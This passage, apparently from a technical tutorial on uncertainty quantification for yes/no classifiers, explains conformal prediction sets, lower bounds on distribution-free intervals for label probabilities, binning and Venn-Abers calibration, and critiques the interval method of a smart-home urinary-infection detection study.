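- "No" is in the set when f(x) is at most q.

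With q = 0.7, the set includes "yes" if the score is at least 0.3 and "no" if the score is at most 0.7. With q = 0.3, it includes "yes" if the score is at least 0.7 and "no" if the score is at most 0.3. The table gives the intervals, cut to the range from 0 to 1, and the resulting sets.

| Score | Interval with q = 0.7 | Set | Interval with q = 0.3 | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 to 1 | yes | 0.5 to 1 | yes |
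| 0.6 | 0 to 1 | yes, no | 0.3 to 0.9 | empty |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | yes, no | 0.2 to 0.8 | empty |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.9 | no | 0 to 0.5 | no |

A set with both labels always includes the correct one but gives the moderators no information, while an empty set is always wrong. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) treats both as refusals to predict. A set holds both labels when they cannot be separated with enough confidence, and it is empty when neither label reaches the required confidence. The coverage guarantee applies to all sets together, including those with both labels, so the error rate among single-label sets can exceed α.

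Empty sets appear when the classifier is more accurate than the error level requires. Suppose a threshold of 0.5 gives the right verdict for 97% of messages, but the developers allow 10% misses. The method then sets q far enough below 0.5 that about 10% of the sets miss the true label. Wrong single labels account for at most 3 percentage points of these misses, so at least about 7% of the sets must be empty. The developers can avoid empty sets by choosing a lower α. They can also replace each empty set with the likelier label, which can only raise coverage.

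The set for a given message contains every label whose conformal p-value, described earlier, exceeds α. Suppose a message scores 0.8 and its p-values are 0.08 for "no" and 0.55 for "yes". The set contains both labels if α is below 0.08, only "yes" if α is between 0.08 and 0.55, and neither if α is above 0.55.

### Why 0.1 to 1 is not a range for the probability

With q = 0.7, a message that scores 0.8 gets the interval from 0.1 to 1. The lower end is the score minus q, and q is a distance between a score and a verdict, not between a score and a probability. The interval therefore does not mean that the chance of a "yes" is between 10% and 100%.

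The interval from 0.2 to 0.8, which a score of 0.5 gets when q = 0.3, is even more misleading. It looks cautious as a range for the label probability and could well be correct. But it contains neither 0 nor 1, so as a prediction of the verdict it is an empty set and certain to be wrong.

Intervals can also cover verdicts at the promised rate without ever containing the label probability. Suppose every message has a 92% chance of a "yes", and an overconfident model gives them all a score of 0.99. About 92% of the calibration errors are 0.01 and the rest are 0.99. With α = 0.1 and a large calibration set, q is 0.01, and every message gets the interval from 0.98 to 1. This interval contains the verdict for 92% of messages, more than the required 90%, but it never contains the label probability of 0.92.

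### The three targets compared

Let π(x) be the label probability for a case with features x. The three possible targets of an interval have different guarantees:

| Target | Guarantee | Shortest answer if the true distribution were known |
|---|---|---|
| Observed number Y, such as a mean rating | P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α | An interval wide enough for the natural variation in Y |
| Label Y, either 0 or 1 | P(Y ∈ S(X)) ≥ 1 − α | One label if the verdict is nearly certain, often both if it is not |
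| Label probability π(X) | P(π(X) ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α | The single number π(X) |

The *Binary Classification* page in the documentation for MAPIE, a Python library for conformal prediction, also lists prediction sets and confidence intervals as separate approaches, alongside calibration.

An interval for the label probability would be most useful when verdicts are hard to predict. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, consider cases in which every label probability is 0.5. With α = 0.1, a valid prediction set must contain both labels for at least 80% of cases. If it contains only one label for the other 20%, it will miss the true label in half of them, which uses up the allowed 10% of misses. Better models and more data would not help, because the verdicts are random. An interval for the label probability could in principle shrink to the single point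 0.5, and the moderators would then know exactly how uncertain the verdict is.

Coverage of the label probability is much harder to check than coverage of the outcome. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, point out that anyone can test a prediction interval by setting aside some cases and counting how many outcomes it contains. This test is impossible for the label probability because nobody can observe that probability.

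### A minimum length that more data cannot reduce

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, asked whether any method can give short intervals for the label probability π(X) without assumptions about the distribution. The required guarantee is fairly weak, because the interval must contain π(X) with probability at least 1 − α only on average over new cases, not for each case separately. But the guarantee must hold for every possible distribution of independent cases.

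Barber proved that if the distribution is nonatomic, an interval with this guarantee must also contain the label with probability at least 1 − α. Nonatomic means that no single case has a positive probability, so the same case practically never occurs twice. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer had already proved a closely related result in their 2005 book on conformal prediction.

The proof compares two situations that the data cannot distinguish:

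1. Imagine an archive of a billion different messages from the ordinary stream, each with one permanent verdict.
2. Draw 1,000 calibration messages and one new message from the archive at random, returning each message after drawing it.
3. In the archive, the label probability of a message is 1 if its verdict is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". An interval that contains the label probability 90% of the time therefore also contains the verdict 90% of the time.
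4. The chance of drawing any message twice is only about 1 in 2,000. Without a repeat, the 1,001 messages look exactly like fresh ones from the stream. On the stream itself, the interval must therefore contain the verdict at least 89.95% of the time.

A large enough archive brings this figure as close to 90% as desired. The verdicts in the stream may be coin tosses, while those in the archive are fixed, but a method that is given each message only once cannot distinguish the two cases, so its intervals have to be valid for both.

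A variation on this argument shows how long the intervals must be. Suppose every message in the stream has a label probability of 0.5, while each message in the archive has its own label probability, chosen uniformly between 0 and 1 and used to draw a verdict whenever the message comes up. Half of all verdicts are "yes" in both cases, and the data look the same unless a message repeats. In the archive, the interval must contain the new message's hidden probability 90% of the time. The data contain no information about this probability, so the chance that it falls inside the interval equals the interval's average length, which must therefore be at least 0.9.

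This minimum is the same for a thousand calibration messages as for a billion. If the developers knew that the label probability was constant, they could estimate it to within about 0.001 from a million verdicts. Without that knowledge, a distribution-free interval has to cover nearly the whole scale.

If every case has the same label probability t, and t is at most 0.5, Barber gives the minimum average length as

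1 − α/(2t) if α is less than t, and t/(2α) if α is at least t but less than 0.5.

For t above 0.5, the formula uses 1 − t in place of t. With t = 0.5 and α = 0.1, it gives 1 − 0.1/1 = 0.9, as in the argument above. The table shows other values.

| Label probability of every case | Minimum length at α = 0.1 | Minimum length at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
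| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Short intervals are therefore possible only if most verdicts are nearly certain, and then a prediction set is already informative. If label probabilities vary between 0.2 and 0.8, the average length at α = 0.1 is at least 0.75. If half the messages have certain verdicts and the other half are coin tosses, the minimum average length is 0.4. A method could reach this minimum by giving each certain message a single-point interval and using all its allowed misses on the coin tosses, whose intervals would average 0.8 in length.

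If the method returns a set with gaps, "length" here means the total length of its parts. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a set can cover the label and still be short, because the set {0, 0.5, 1} contains every possible verdict and has length zero. The argument with uniformly chosen probabilities excludes such sets, because a randomly chosen number almost never equals one of three points.

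Barber also constructed a method that produces intervals with close to the minimum average length when the label probabilities can be estimated well. If every label probability is 0.5 and α = 0.1, the ideal version returns the whole interval from 0 to 1 for a random 90% of messages and an empty set for the rest. It has 90% coverage and an average length of 0.9, but gives no information about any message.

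Despite this result, a model's estimated label probabilities may approach the true values for every message, given enough data. But no method can turn these estimates into short intervals that are guaranteed to be valid for every distribution.

A similar limit applies to the average of a numerical outcome. For ratings between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that an interval for the expected rating has an average length of at least 2(1 − α)σ², where σ² is a lower bound on the variance of ratings among cases with the same features. If these ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2 and α = 0.1, the minimum is 0.072, which would be tolerable. The limit is most severe for yes/no outcomes because they can vary much more.

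The textbook also connects this limit to conformal coverage holding only on average. Whether a prediction set misses the true label is itself a yes/no outcome, so the chance of a miss for a particular message is also a label probability. A method that could determine such probabilities precisely could also certify a prediction set's coverage for particular kinds of message. Without further assumptions, both tasks are impossible for the same reason.

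### Intervals that depend only on the score

Developers could choose an easier target: how often messages with the same score get a "yes", rather than the chance of a "yes" for one particular text. This frequency is P(Y = 1 | f(X)), which a calibrated score should equal. It pools all messages with the same score, such as 0.8, however much their texts differ.

Gupta and colleagues showed that this does not remove the difficulty if the score varies continuously. Two messages then almost never have the same score, so the archive argument works for scores as it did for texts. An interval that is valid for every distribution must again contain the label with probability at least 1 − α whenever the distribution of scores is nonatomic.

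From this they derived a minimum width in a few steps. Take a distribution in which every label probability is 0.5. The interval contains 0.5 with probability at least 1 − α, and it contains the verdict, 0 or 1, with probability at least 1 − α. It therefore contains both with probability at least 1 − 2α, and it must then be at least 0.5 wide. The expected width is at least

0.5 × (1 − 2α) = 0.5 − α,

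or 0.4 at α = 0.1. The result concerns the existence of such a distribution, so intervals could be narrower on other data. However, 0.5 − α is a conservative figure for this distribution. Barber's argument with uniformly chosen probabilities also works when the score is the only feature, and it gives a minimum of 0.9.

The result affects the usual ways of calibrating a classifier. Platt scaling converts scores to probabilities by fitting an S-shaped curve with two parameters. Temperature scaling converts a score to the logit scale, divides it by a fitted number T and converts it back. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.91 becomes 0.76. Both methods preserve the order of the scores and never map two different scores to the same value.

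Suppose a developer could guarantee, for every distribution, that a rescaled score h(x) is within ε of the actual frequency of "yes" with probability at least 1 − α. Then h(x) ± ε would be a distribution-free interval of width 2ε for that frequency. Because the rescaling assigns different values to different scores, messages that share a rescaled score also share an original score, so the frequency of "yes" among them is the same under either score. The minimum width therefore applies, and 2ε must be at least 0.5 − α. At α = 0.1, these methods cannot guarantee accuracy better than ±0.2, however many calibration messages the developer uses. Gupta and colleagues prove this for every method that assigns different values to different scores, including beta calibration, a more flexible relative of Platt scaling.

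Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that Platt and temperature scaling can still work well on real data. The fitted curve may be close to the true relation between scores and frequencies, but its accuracy then depends on the shape of that relation. Measuring calibration error does not fully establish how accurate the curve is, because the measurement groups similar scores together. If the scores vary continuously, grouping underestimates the error, since scores that are too high and scores that are too low can cancel out within a group.

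### If the same cases or scores recur

The proofs assume that cases practically never repeat. Repeated cases help because they reveal noise in the labels. If two identical messages get different verdicts, the label probability for that message cannot be 0 or 1, so the data cannot have come from the archive with permanent verdicts.

Lee and Barber studied how much cases must repeat for a distribution-free interval to shrink. They define the effective support size, M, as the number of distinct cases needed to account for most of the probability. If M is much larger than n², where n is the number of labelled cases, nearly all cases in the sample are different, and the interval's average length cannot approach zero. If M is much smaller than n², the average length can shrink, and the shortest possible is proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2).

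The threshold is n² because n cases form about n²/2 pairs, and any pair can match. With 1,000 calibration messages and 10,000 equally likely texts, about 50 pairs would match, although 90% of the texts would not appear in the sample. Those matches are enough to estimate how accurate a model's probabilities are on average. Lee and Barber's method compares the model's prediction with the average label for each repeated case, subtracts the part of the difference that noise would produce, and uses the result to set one width for all cases. Its coverage does not depend on the model's quality, but a poor model gives wide intervals.

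This could work for structured data. A medical form with ten yes/no questions has at most 1,024 different answers, and some will be much more common than others. Free text is less suitable because there are so many possible messages, although copied spam repeats. Collecting unlabelled messages would not help. Lee and Barber show that the same lower bound applies even if the developers know exactly how often each message occurs, because they still don't know how the verdicts on each message vary.

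Scores repeat more easily than texts. If a score can take only a finite or countable number of values, the minimum from Gupta and colleagues does not apply, since some values must have a positive probability. For each value, the developers can count how often the verdict was "yes". Angelopoulos and colleagues give the following interval for a value that occurs m times in the calibration data:

observed frequency ± √(log(2/α)/(2m)).

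Suppose a model rates messages from 1 to 10, and 700 of the 1,000 calibration messages with a rating of 8 got a "yes". At α = 0.1, the interval for the probability of a "yes" at that rating is 0.70 ± 0.04. This assumes that the messages are independent, but nothing about the model or the distribution. With 100 messages at that rating, the margin would be 0.12, and with 10 it would be 0.39.

Limiting a score to a finite number of values is therefore not enough in practice. Computers store every score with limited precision, but a score with six decimal places can take about a million values, which equals n² for 1,000 calibration messages. Rounding to two decimals leaves 101 values, with about ten calibration messages each if the scores are evenly spread, and the intervals are still very wide. The reasoning guard from the first section is at the other extreme, with almost all its scores at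 zero or one. The frequency of "yes" at those two scores would be easy to estimate, but it would be an average over very different messages.

### If the label probability changes smoothly

Statisticians have long built short intervals for π(x) by assuming that similar cases have similar label probabilities. They can then estimate the probability for one case from the labels of similar cases.

For example, suppose 400 calibration messages have scores between 0.75 and 0.85, and 300 of them are labeled "yes". At α = 0.1, the margin of error for the average frequency of "yes" in this range is about 0.06. If the frequency changes no faster than the score, the frequency at exactly 0.8 can differ from this average by up to 0.05. The interval is then 0.75 ± 0.11, or 0.64 to 0.86. If the frequency can change five times as fast, the difference can be up to 0.25, and the interval extends from 0.44 to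 1. The width of the interval therefore depends heavily on how smooth the developers assume the relation to be.

The data cannot confirm this assumption. Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate the problem with two curves drawn over the same data. One is smooth, with the outcomes scattered around it, while the other jumps to follow almost every outcome. If no case repeats, any finite sample is compatible with both. Assuming smoothness is often reasonable and excludes the second curve, but the resulting interval is no longer distribution-free.

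The interval also shrinks more slowly when there are more features. If the label probability cannot change faster than a known rate, the interval's length shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/(2 + d)), where n is the number of cases and d is the number of features. With the score as the only feature, this factor is 0.1 for 1,000 cases and 0.01 for a million. With ten features, it is 0.56 and 0.32, so a thousand times as much data shortens the interval by less than half. For text, it is also unclear which messages count as similar, since adding the word "not" can reverse the verdict.

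Developers who do not want to assume smoothness can instead estimate a "blurred" version of π(x), which Angelopoulos and colleagues describe as an average over all cases that gives more weight to those similar to x. Valid intervals for this average exist for any distribution of independent cases, and they become short when there are many similar cases. Binning and Venn-Abers prediction also replace the probability for an individual case with a frequency in a group of cases. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, take a related approach to the expected value of a numerical outcome. Their intervals are valid for any distribution of exchangeable cases, and they prove that the version based on isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases, becomes arbitrarily narrow under additional structural assumptions. With these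 methods, developers need an assumption such as smoothness only if they want to treat the group average as the probability for a particular message.

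## Intervals for a probability: binning and Venn-Abers prediction

The simplest way to get a valid interval for a probability is to divide the scale of scores into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and count how often the calibration messages in each bin got a "yes". A new message gets the frequency for its bin, with a margin of error. The minimum widths from the previous section do not apply to such a coarse score.

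Gupta and colleagues give a margin that holds for all bins at once. Let π_b be the chance of a "yes" in bin b, p_b the observed frequency among its N_b calibration messages, and V_b = p_b(1 − p_b) the variance of their verdicts. With B bins, the probability is at least 1 − α that every bin satisfies

|π_b − p_b| ≤ √(2V_b ln(3B/α)/N_b) + 3 ln(3B/α)/N_b.

This is an empirical Bernstein bound, which is tighter when the observed variance is small. It requires that the messages be independent and that the developers choose the bins without looking at the calibration verdicts.

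Suppose there are ten bins with 1,000 calibration messages each, and half the messages in one bin got a "yes", so the variance is 0.25. At α = 0.1, ln(3B/α) is ln 300, or about 5.70. The first term is √(2 × 0.25 × 5.70/1,000) ≈ 0.053, the second is 3 × 5.70/1,000 ≈ 0.017, and the interval is 0.50 ± 0.07. In a bin where only 2% of the messages got a "yes", the margin is 0.03. The simpler formula from the previous section, adjusted to hold for ten bins at once, gives ±0.05 whatever the frequency of "yes". The Bernstein bound therefore gives a narrower interval only in bins where fewer than about 12% or more than about 88% of the messages got a "yes".

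Some bins of equal width can have hardly any messages, so Gupta and colleagues also analyse bins that hold roughly equal numbers of messages. The developers set the boundaries with one part of the calibration set and count the verdicts in the other. The first part can stay small as the second grows.

The margin also assumes that the developers fix the number of calibration messages in advance. If they keep collecting messages until the interval looks narrow enough, they need a version of the bound that holds at every sample size. In the example, that version gives about ±0.19 instead of ±0.07.

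The main limitation is that the interval describes the bin as a whole. Suppose half the messages in a bin are certain to get a "yes" and the other half have a 50% chance. The frequency for the bin is 0.75, and an interval from 0.69 to 0.81 is right for the bin but does not contain the label probability of any of its messages. Smaller bins would separate some of these messages, but only if their scores differ, and the margin grows quickly as the bins shrink. If the developers spread the same 10,000 messages over 100 bins, the margin at a frequency of 0.5 is 0.44.

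### How Venn-Abers prediction works

*Venn-Abers Predictors* (Vovk and Petej, 2012) introduced Venn-Abers prediction, which uses the verdicts to determine the groups. It does this with isotonic regression, which finds the curve that best fits the verdicts among all curves that never decrease as the score rises. "Abers" comes from the initials of the five people who wrote the 1955 paper behind this technique.

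An isotonic curve is easy to fit by hand. You sort the messages by score and code each verdict as 1 or 0. Whenever a message or group has a higher average than the next one up, you merge the two and give them their joint average. You stop when the averages never decrease as the score rises.

The original method retrained the classifier twice for every new message. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, made it faster by training the classifier once and keeping a separate calibration set. Each new message then requires four steps:

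1. Compute the message's score.
2. Add the message to the calibration set with the verdict "no" and fit an isotonic curve. Its value at the new message is p0.
3. Change the verdict to "yes" and fit the curve again. Its value at the new message is p1.
4. Report the pair p0 and p1. The first is always smaller.

Suppose there are ten calibration messages, and a new message scores 0.65.

| Score | Verdict | Curve if the new verdict is "no" | Curve if the new verdict is "yes" |
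|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | yes | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.40 | no | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | no | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| **0.65** | **new** | **0.50** | **0.75** |
| 0.70 | yes | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | no | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | yes | 1 | 1 |

The messages from 0.30 to 0.50 form a group because a "yes" comes before two "no" verdicts. The new message belongs to the group from 0.60 to 0.80. If its verdict is "no", two of the four messages in this group are "yes", so p0 = 0.5. If its verdict is "yes", three of the four are, so p1 = 0.75.

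Many applications need a single probability. Vovk and Petej derive one from the log loss, which is −ln p if the verdict is "yes" and −ln(1 − p) if it is "no". With hindsight, the right member of the pair is p1 for a "yes" and p0 for a "no". They choose p so that it adds the same extra loss in both cases:

p1/p = (1 − p0)/(1 − p), which gives p = p1/(1 − p0 + p1).

In the example, p = 0.75/1.25 = 0.6, which is slightly closer to 0.5 than the midpoint of 0.625. The merged value is never exactly 0 or 1, so a single wrong prediction cannot produce an infinite log loss, but Vovk and colleagues acknowledge that merging the pair gives up the formal guarantee.

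### Which number is calibrated

Let P be the member of the pair that matches the true verdict, so P is p1 if the verdict is "yes" and p0 if it is "no". Vovk and Petej proved that P is perfectly calibrated when the cases are independent draws from one distribution.

The proof again relies on the new message being equally likely to be any of the 11 messages. Suppose the true verdict in the example is "yes", so the last column of the table gives the correct curve. Suppose also that someone sees all 11 messages with their verdicts and is told only that the new one is in the group with the value 0.75. The new message is equally likely to be any of the four in that group, and three of them are "yes", so the chance of a "yes" is exactly 0.75. The same argument works for every group, because isotonic regression gives each group a value equal to its share of "yes" verdicts.

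Nobody can compute P before the verdict is known. With an empty calibration set, the method gives p0 = 0 and p1 = 1. P then equals the verdict, so it is perfectly calibrated, but the pair contains no information. If p0 and p1 are 0.70 and 0.71, the choice between them hardly matters, and either one should be approximately calibrated.

A weaker consequence, which is easier to use, is that the overall frequency of "yes" lies between the expected values of p0 and p1. Even this can fail if the developers reuse the training messages as the calibration set. Vovk and Petej construct a classifier that gives every case outside its training set a higher score than any case in it. In their example, half of all cases are "yes", but the typical interval runs from about 2/3 to 1.

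### Why the interval can miss the true probability

A simple example shows that the Venn-Abers interval can miss the true probability even if the cases are independent and come from the same distribution. *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, a benchmark by Manokhin and Grønhaug (January 2026), describes the interval as "guaranteed to contain the true probability" under these conditions, but this does not follow from the Venn-Abers guarantee.

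Suppose every message has a label probability of exactly 0.3, and the classifier gives them all the same score. Of 1,000 calibration messages, k are "yes". Both isotonic curves are flat, so the pair is k/1,001 and (k + 1)/1,001. This interval contains 0.3 only if k is exactly 300, which happens in about 2.8% of calibration samples. In an ordinary sample with 315 "yes" verdicts, the interval runs from 0.3147 to 0.3157.

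The true probability in this example is 0.3 for both the single message and all messages with that score, so the claim is false either way. The calibration guarantee still holds. If 315 of the 1,001 verdicts, including the new one, are "yes", the new message is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so its chance of being a "yes" is 315/1,001. This is an average over many possible calibration samples, some with too many "yes" verdicts and some with too few. A single bin with the same 1,000 messages would give 0.315 ± 0.05, which contains 0.3.

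When label probabilities differ between messages, the intervals can also be wrong for every message. If 30% of the messages are certain to be "yes" and the rest "no", every label probability is 0 or 1, but the classifier with the constant score produces the same intervals near 0.3. The impossibility results in the previous section rule out any general repair that keeps the intervals short.

Other descriptions of the method are more careful. Angelopoulos and colleagues say the interval contains a calibrated prediction. Petej and Vovk (2026), in *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors*, aim only for the expected outcome given coarser information than the case itself. For Venn-Abers prediction, that information is the case's group in the fitted curve.

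### How well the merged value performs

The merged value has no guarantee, but it often improves on a classifier's original scores. Vovk and colleagues tested it with six classifiers on the standard Adult dataset, using 4,000 cases for training and 1,000 for calibration. It had a lower log loss than Platt scaling with all six, such as 0.484 instead of 0.553 with naive Bayes. Ordinary isotonic regression had an infinite log loss every time because it gave a probability of zero to some outcomes that occurred. A cross-validated version, which uses each part of the training data in turn for calibration and combines the results, did better still with all six.

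Manokhin and Grønhaug ran a much larger comparison, with 21 classifiers on yes/no tasks from TabArena, a collection of tabular datasets. They tested five calibration methods: Venn-Abers prediction, beta calibration, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and Pearsonify, a recent package that builds intervals around predicted probabilities.

Venn-Abers prediction reduced the log loss the most, by 14.2% on average, compared with 13.7% for beta calibration and 9.8% for Platt scaling. Isotonic regression increased it slightly, and Pearsonify increased it markedly. Beta calibration reduced the log loss most often, in 67.1% of cases, compared with 63.2% for Venn-Abers prediction and 49.8% for Platt scaling. However, Venn-Abers prediction was less likely than beta calibration to make the log loss drastically worse.

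The gains were smaller on the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome and penalises confident mistakes less severely. Venn-Abers prediction reduced it by 4.1%, beta calibration by 3.9% and isotonic regression by 3.7%. None of the methods changed accuracy noticeably. Venn-Abers prediction increased the processor time for predictions by about 140% on average, while beta calibration left it almost unchanged.

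Calibration often made strong models worse. TabICL (a pretrained model for tables), CatBoost (a method based on decision trees) and the explainable boosting machine all ranked better on log loss without calibration. This may be partly because calibration leaves fewer cases for training, but Manokhin and Grønhaug point out that their experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the calibration method. Calibration generally helped linear discriminant analysis, a weaker classifier.

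Beta calibration therefore looks like the better default if developers want only a single probability and computing time matters. Venn-Abers prediction is attractive if they want to avoid severe failures or also need the pair of probabilities. The benchmark does not test whether the intervals contain the true probability, which is unknown for real data.

### What the width measures

The width of the interval, p1 − p0, shows how much one additional verdict can change the fitted curve. If both curves put the new message in the same group of m messages, the width is exactly 1/m. The group in the worked example has four messages, so the width is 0.25. A wide interval therefore means few calibration messages support the estimate.

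*Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (van der Laan and Alaa, 2024) interprets the width as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The width shrinks as the calibration set grows and increases when isotonic regression overfits a small sample. Vovk and Petej also consider the width informative and advise against replacing the pair with the merged value.

However, an interval can be narrow even when the sampling error is large. Its width shrinks in proportion to 1/m, while the standard error of a frequency shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m. The table compares the two for a group in which half the messages are "yes".

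| Messages in the group | Venn-Abers width | Standard error of the frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

With 10,000 messages, the standard error is 50 times the width of the interval. Both are small, but the interval's width doesn't indicate how far the estimate may be from the truth. Van der Laan and Alaa (2025) draw a related distinction in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*. The calibration guarantee that averages over calibration sets holds for any sample size, but the individual predictions in the output set are calibrated for one particular calibration set only in large samples.

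The width also doesn't show how much messages in the same group differ or how predictable the verdict is. An interval from 0.500 to 0.501 is extremely narrow, but the two verdicts are about equally likely in that group. A moderator deciding whether to trust the classifier needs to look at where the interval lies as well as how wide it is.

### From yes/no verdicts to numbers

Venn-Abers prediction involves trying both possible verdicts for the new case, but trying every possible outcome is impossible when the outcome can be any number. In August 2026, Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel solved this by starting from a conformal prediction interval for the outcome. They fit isotonic regression twice, using the lower end of that interval as the new case's outcome and then the upper end. The two fitted values form an interval for an expectation-calibrated prediction, which is a prediction that equals the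 average outcome among cases with the same prediction.

A version with fixed bins is easy to calculate. Suppose a new message falls into a bin with 99 calibration messages whose severity ratings average 0.40, and the conformal interval for its rating is 0.19 to 0.81. The average of all 100 ratings would be 0.398 if the new rating were 0.19 and 0.404 if it were 0.81, so these are the ends of the interval for the average. The average that includes the true rating is calibrated, and it lies in this interval whenever the true rating lies between 0.19 and 0.81, which happens at least 90% of the time if α = 0.1.

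For ratings, the developers could use the whole scale from 0 to 1 instead of a conformal interval. The resulting interval would be slightly wider but certain to contain the calibrated prediction. With yes/no outcomes, this method is ordinary Venn-Abers prediction. For outcomes without limits, such as costs, trying every possible value would give an infinitely wide interval, so the conformal step is essential.

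Petej and Vovk handle unbounded outcomes by replacing the most extreme ones with less extreme values from the calibration set. Their guarantee applies to the outcome after this replacement. If the method can replace up to m values at each end of a calibration set of size k, it leaves a new outcome unchanged with probability at least 1 − 2m/(k + 1). In simulations with occasional very large errors, increasing m from 1 to 10 reduced the average interval width from 0.30 to 0.13 standard deviations of the outcome. Single predictions derived from the intervals were somewhat more accurate than the original models' predictions on large datasets, but not on smaller ones.

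The intervals from both papers still describe averages over groups. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel show that, under some technical conditions, the calibrated prediction approaches the expected outcome for the individual case if the model's ranking of cases by expected outcome becomes nearly perfect as the training data grow. A classifier that gives the same score to messages with different label probabilities does not meet this ranking condition.

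They also used their method to predict the number of claims on each of 678,013 French motor insurance policies. More than 95% of the policies had no claims, so at α = 0.05 every conformal set contained at most one number, and every resulting interval was empty or a single point. At α = 0.01 and α = 0, the intervals were narrow for most policies but much wider for those with high predicted claim numbers, where data were scarce.

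At α = 0.01, one model's average interval over the test policies was 7.30 to 7.36 claims per 100 years of insurance, which was below the actual figure of 7.50. At α = 0, which allows every claim number in the data, the average interval was 7.30 to 7.58 and included the actual figure. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel are not surprised by the miss at α = 0.01, because their guarantee holds only on average over training and calibration sets.

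## A test case: intervals for detecting urinary infections at home

*Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (Ugwu, Fritz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses sensors in older adults' homes to alert nurses to possible urinary tract infections (UTIs). Older people often fail to recognise these infections until they are severe, partly because the symptoms can be atypical, such as confusion or falls. The system puts a conformal interval around a yes/no classifier's score and uses it to decide when to abstain. It labels each day "UTI", "No UTI" or "I don't know", and a nurse follows up the "I don't know" days.

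The researchers call their method Conformal-Calibrated Intervals (CCI) and say it has the usual coverage guarantee. However, the formulas in the paper do not give that guarantee and cannot have produced the reported results.

### The data and the formulas

Motion, door, light and temperature sensors monitored each home for a year. Nurses spoke with participants weekly by video or phone and marked the days on which a participant had a UTI. The dataset has 117 labelled days from eight people, 56 with an infection and 61 without. The days without an infection fall immediately before or after a flare-up.

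The classifier is a logistic regression with five inputs, including the number of bathroom visits at night and whether the person had a health event in the previous three days. It outputs a score f(x) between 0 and 1, which the researchers treat as the probability of a UTI. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data, each with 12 days for testing, about 42 for calibration and 63 for training. The error level was α = 0.1.

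CCI builds an interval in four steps:

1. Replace each label y, which is 1 for a UTI and 0 otherwise, with a "centre" y′ = 0.25 + 0.5y. The centre is 0.75 for a UTI and 0.25 for no UTI.
2. For each calibration day with score p, compute the nonconformity score S(p, y′) = (y′ − p)²/σ(p), where σ(p) = 2 − |p − 0.5|.
3. Take as the cutoff q the smallest value that at least 90% of these nonconformity scores do not exceed. With 42 days, this is the 38th smallest.
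4. For a new day, choose the centre c of the predicted class, which is 0.75 if f(x) is at least 0.5 and 0.25 otherwise. The interval contains every number p between 0 and 1 for which S(p, c) ≤ q.

The system answers "UTI" if the lower end of the interval is at least 0.5 and "No UTI" if the upper end is below 0.5. It also answers if a "tail probability" on one side of 0.5 is at least 90%, although the paper gives no formula for this quantity. Otherwise it abstains.

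Ugwu and colleagues intended σ(p) to make the method more cautious about borderline scores, but dividing by it has the opposite effect. Scores of 0.5 and 1 are equally far from the UTI centre of 0.75. On a day with an infection, though, the confident and correct score of 1 has a nonconformity score of 0.042, higher than the 0.031 for the undecided score of 0.5.

### The reported results

The researchers compared CCI with the plain classifier, which answers every day, and with a simple interval method. The simple method averages the probabilities given by the decision trees that make up a random forest, and its interval extends one standard deviation of those probabilities on either side of the average. The table gives means over the 20 splits with the reported spreads. For the two interval methods, accuracy, precision (the share of UTI alerts that are right) and recall (the share of UTI days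 that the method detects) include only the days on which the method answered.

| | Plain classifier | Simple intervals | CCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.69 ± 0.15 | 0.71 ± 0.26 | 0.72 ± 0.16 |
| Precision | 0.68 ± 0.15 | 0.60 ± 0.41 | 0.74 ± 0.17 |
| Recall | 0.77 ± 0.15 | 0.61 ± 0.40 | 0.78 ± 0.17 |
| Share of days with abstention | none | 0.73 ± 0.12 | 0.22 ± 0.14 |
| Interval width | none | 0.60 ± 0.06 | 0.20 ± 0.05 |

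CCI's recall is practically the same as the plain classifier's. The paper's text makes the gain look larger because it lists the plain classifier's recall as 0.68, which is its precision in the results table. A test set of 12 days has only about six infections, so one missed infection changes recall by about 17 percentage points.

Accuracy rose by only three points even though CCI set aside 22% of the days. If CCI gives the same answers as the plain classifier on the remaining days, the plain classifier would have been right on roughly 58% of the days CCI set aside, compared with 72% of the rest. CCI therefore abstains on days that are only somewhat harder to classify.

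The simple intervals are a weak baseline for judging CCI's abstention. They measure how much individual trees disagree, and single trees vary far more than their average does. With a typical margin of 0.3, the simple method can classify a day only if the average is below 0.2 or at least 0.8, apart from the tail rule. It classified about three of the 12 test days per split, and none in one split. Comparing CCI with the plain classifier abstaining on the 22% of days with scores closest to 0.5 would have been more informative.

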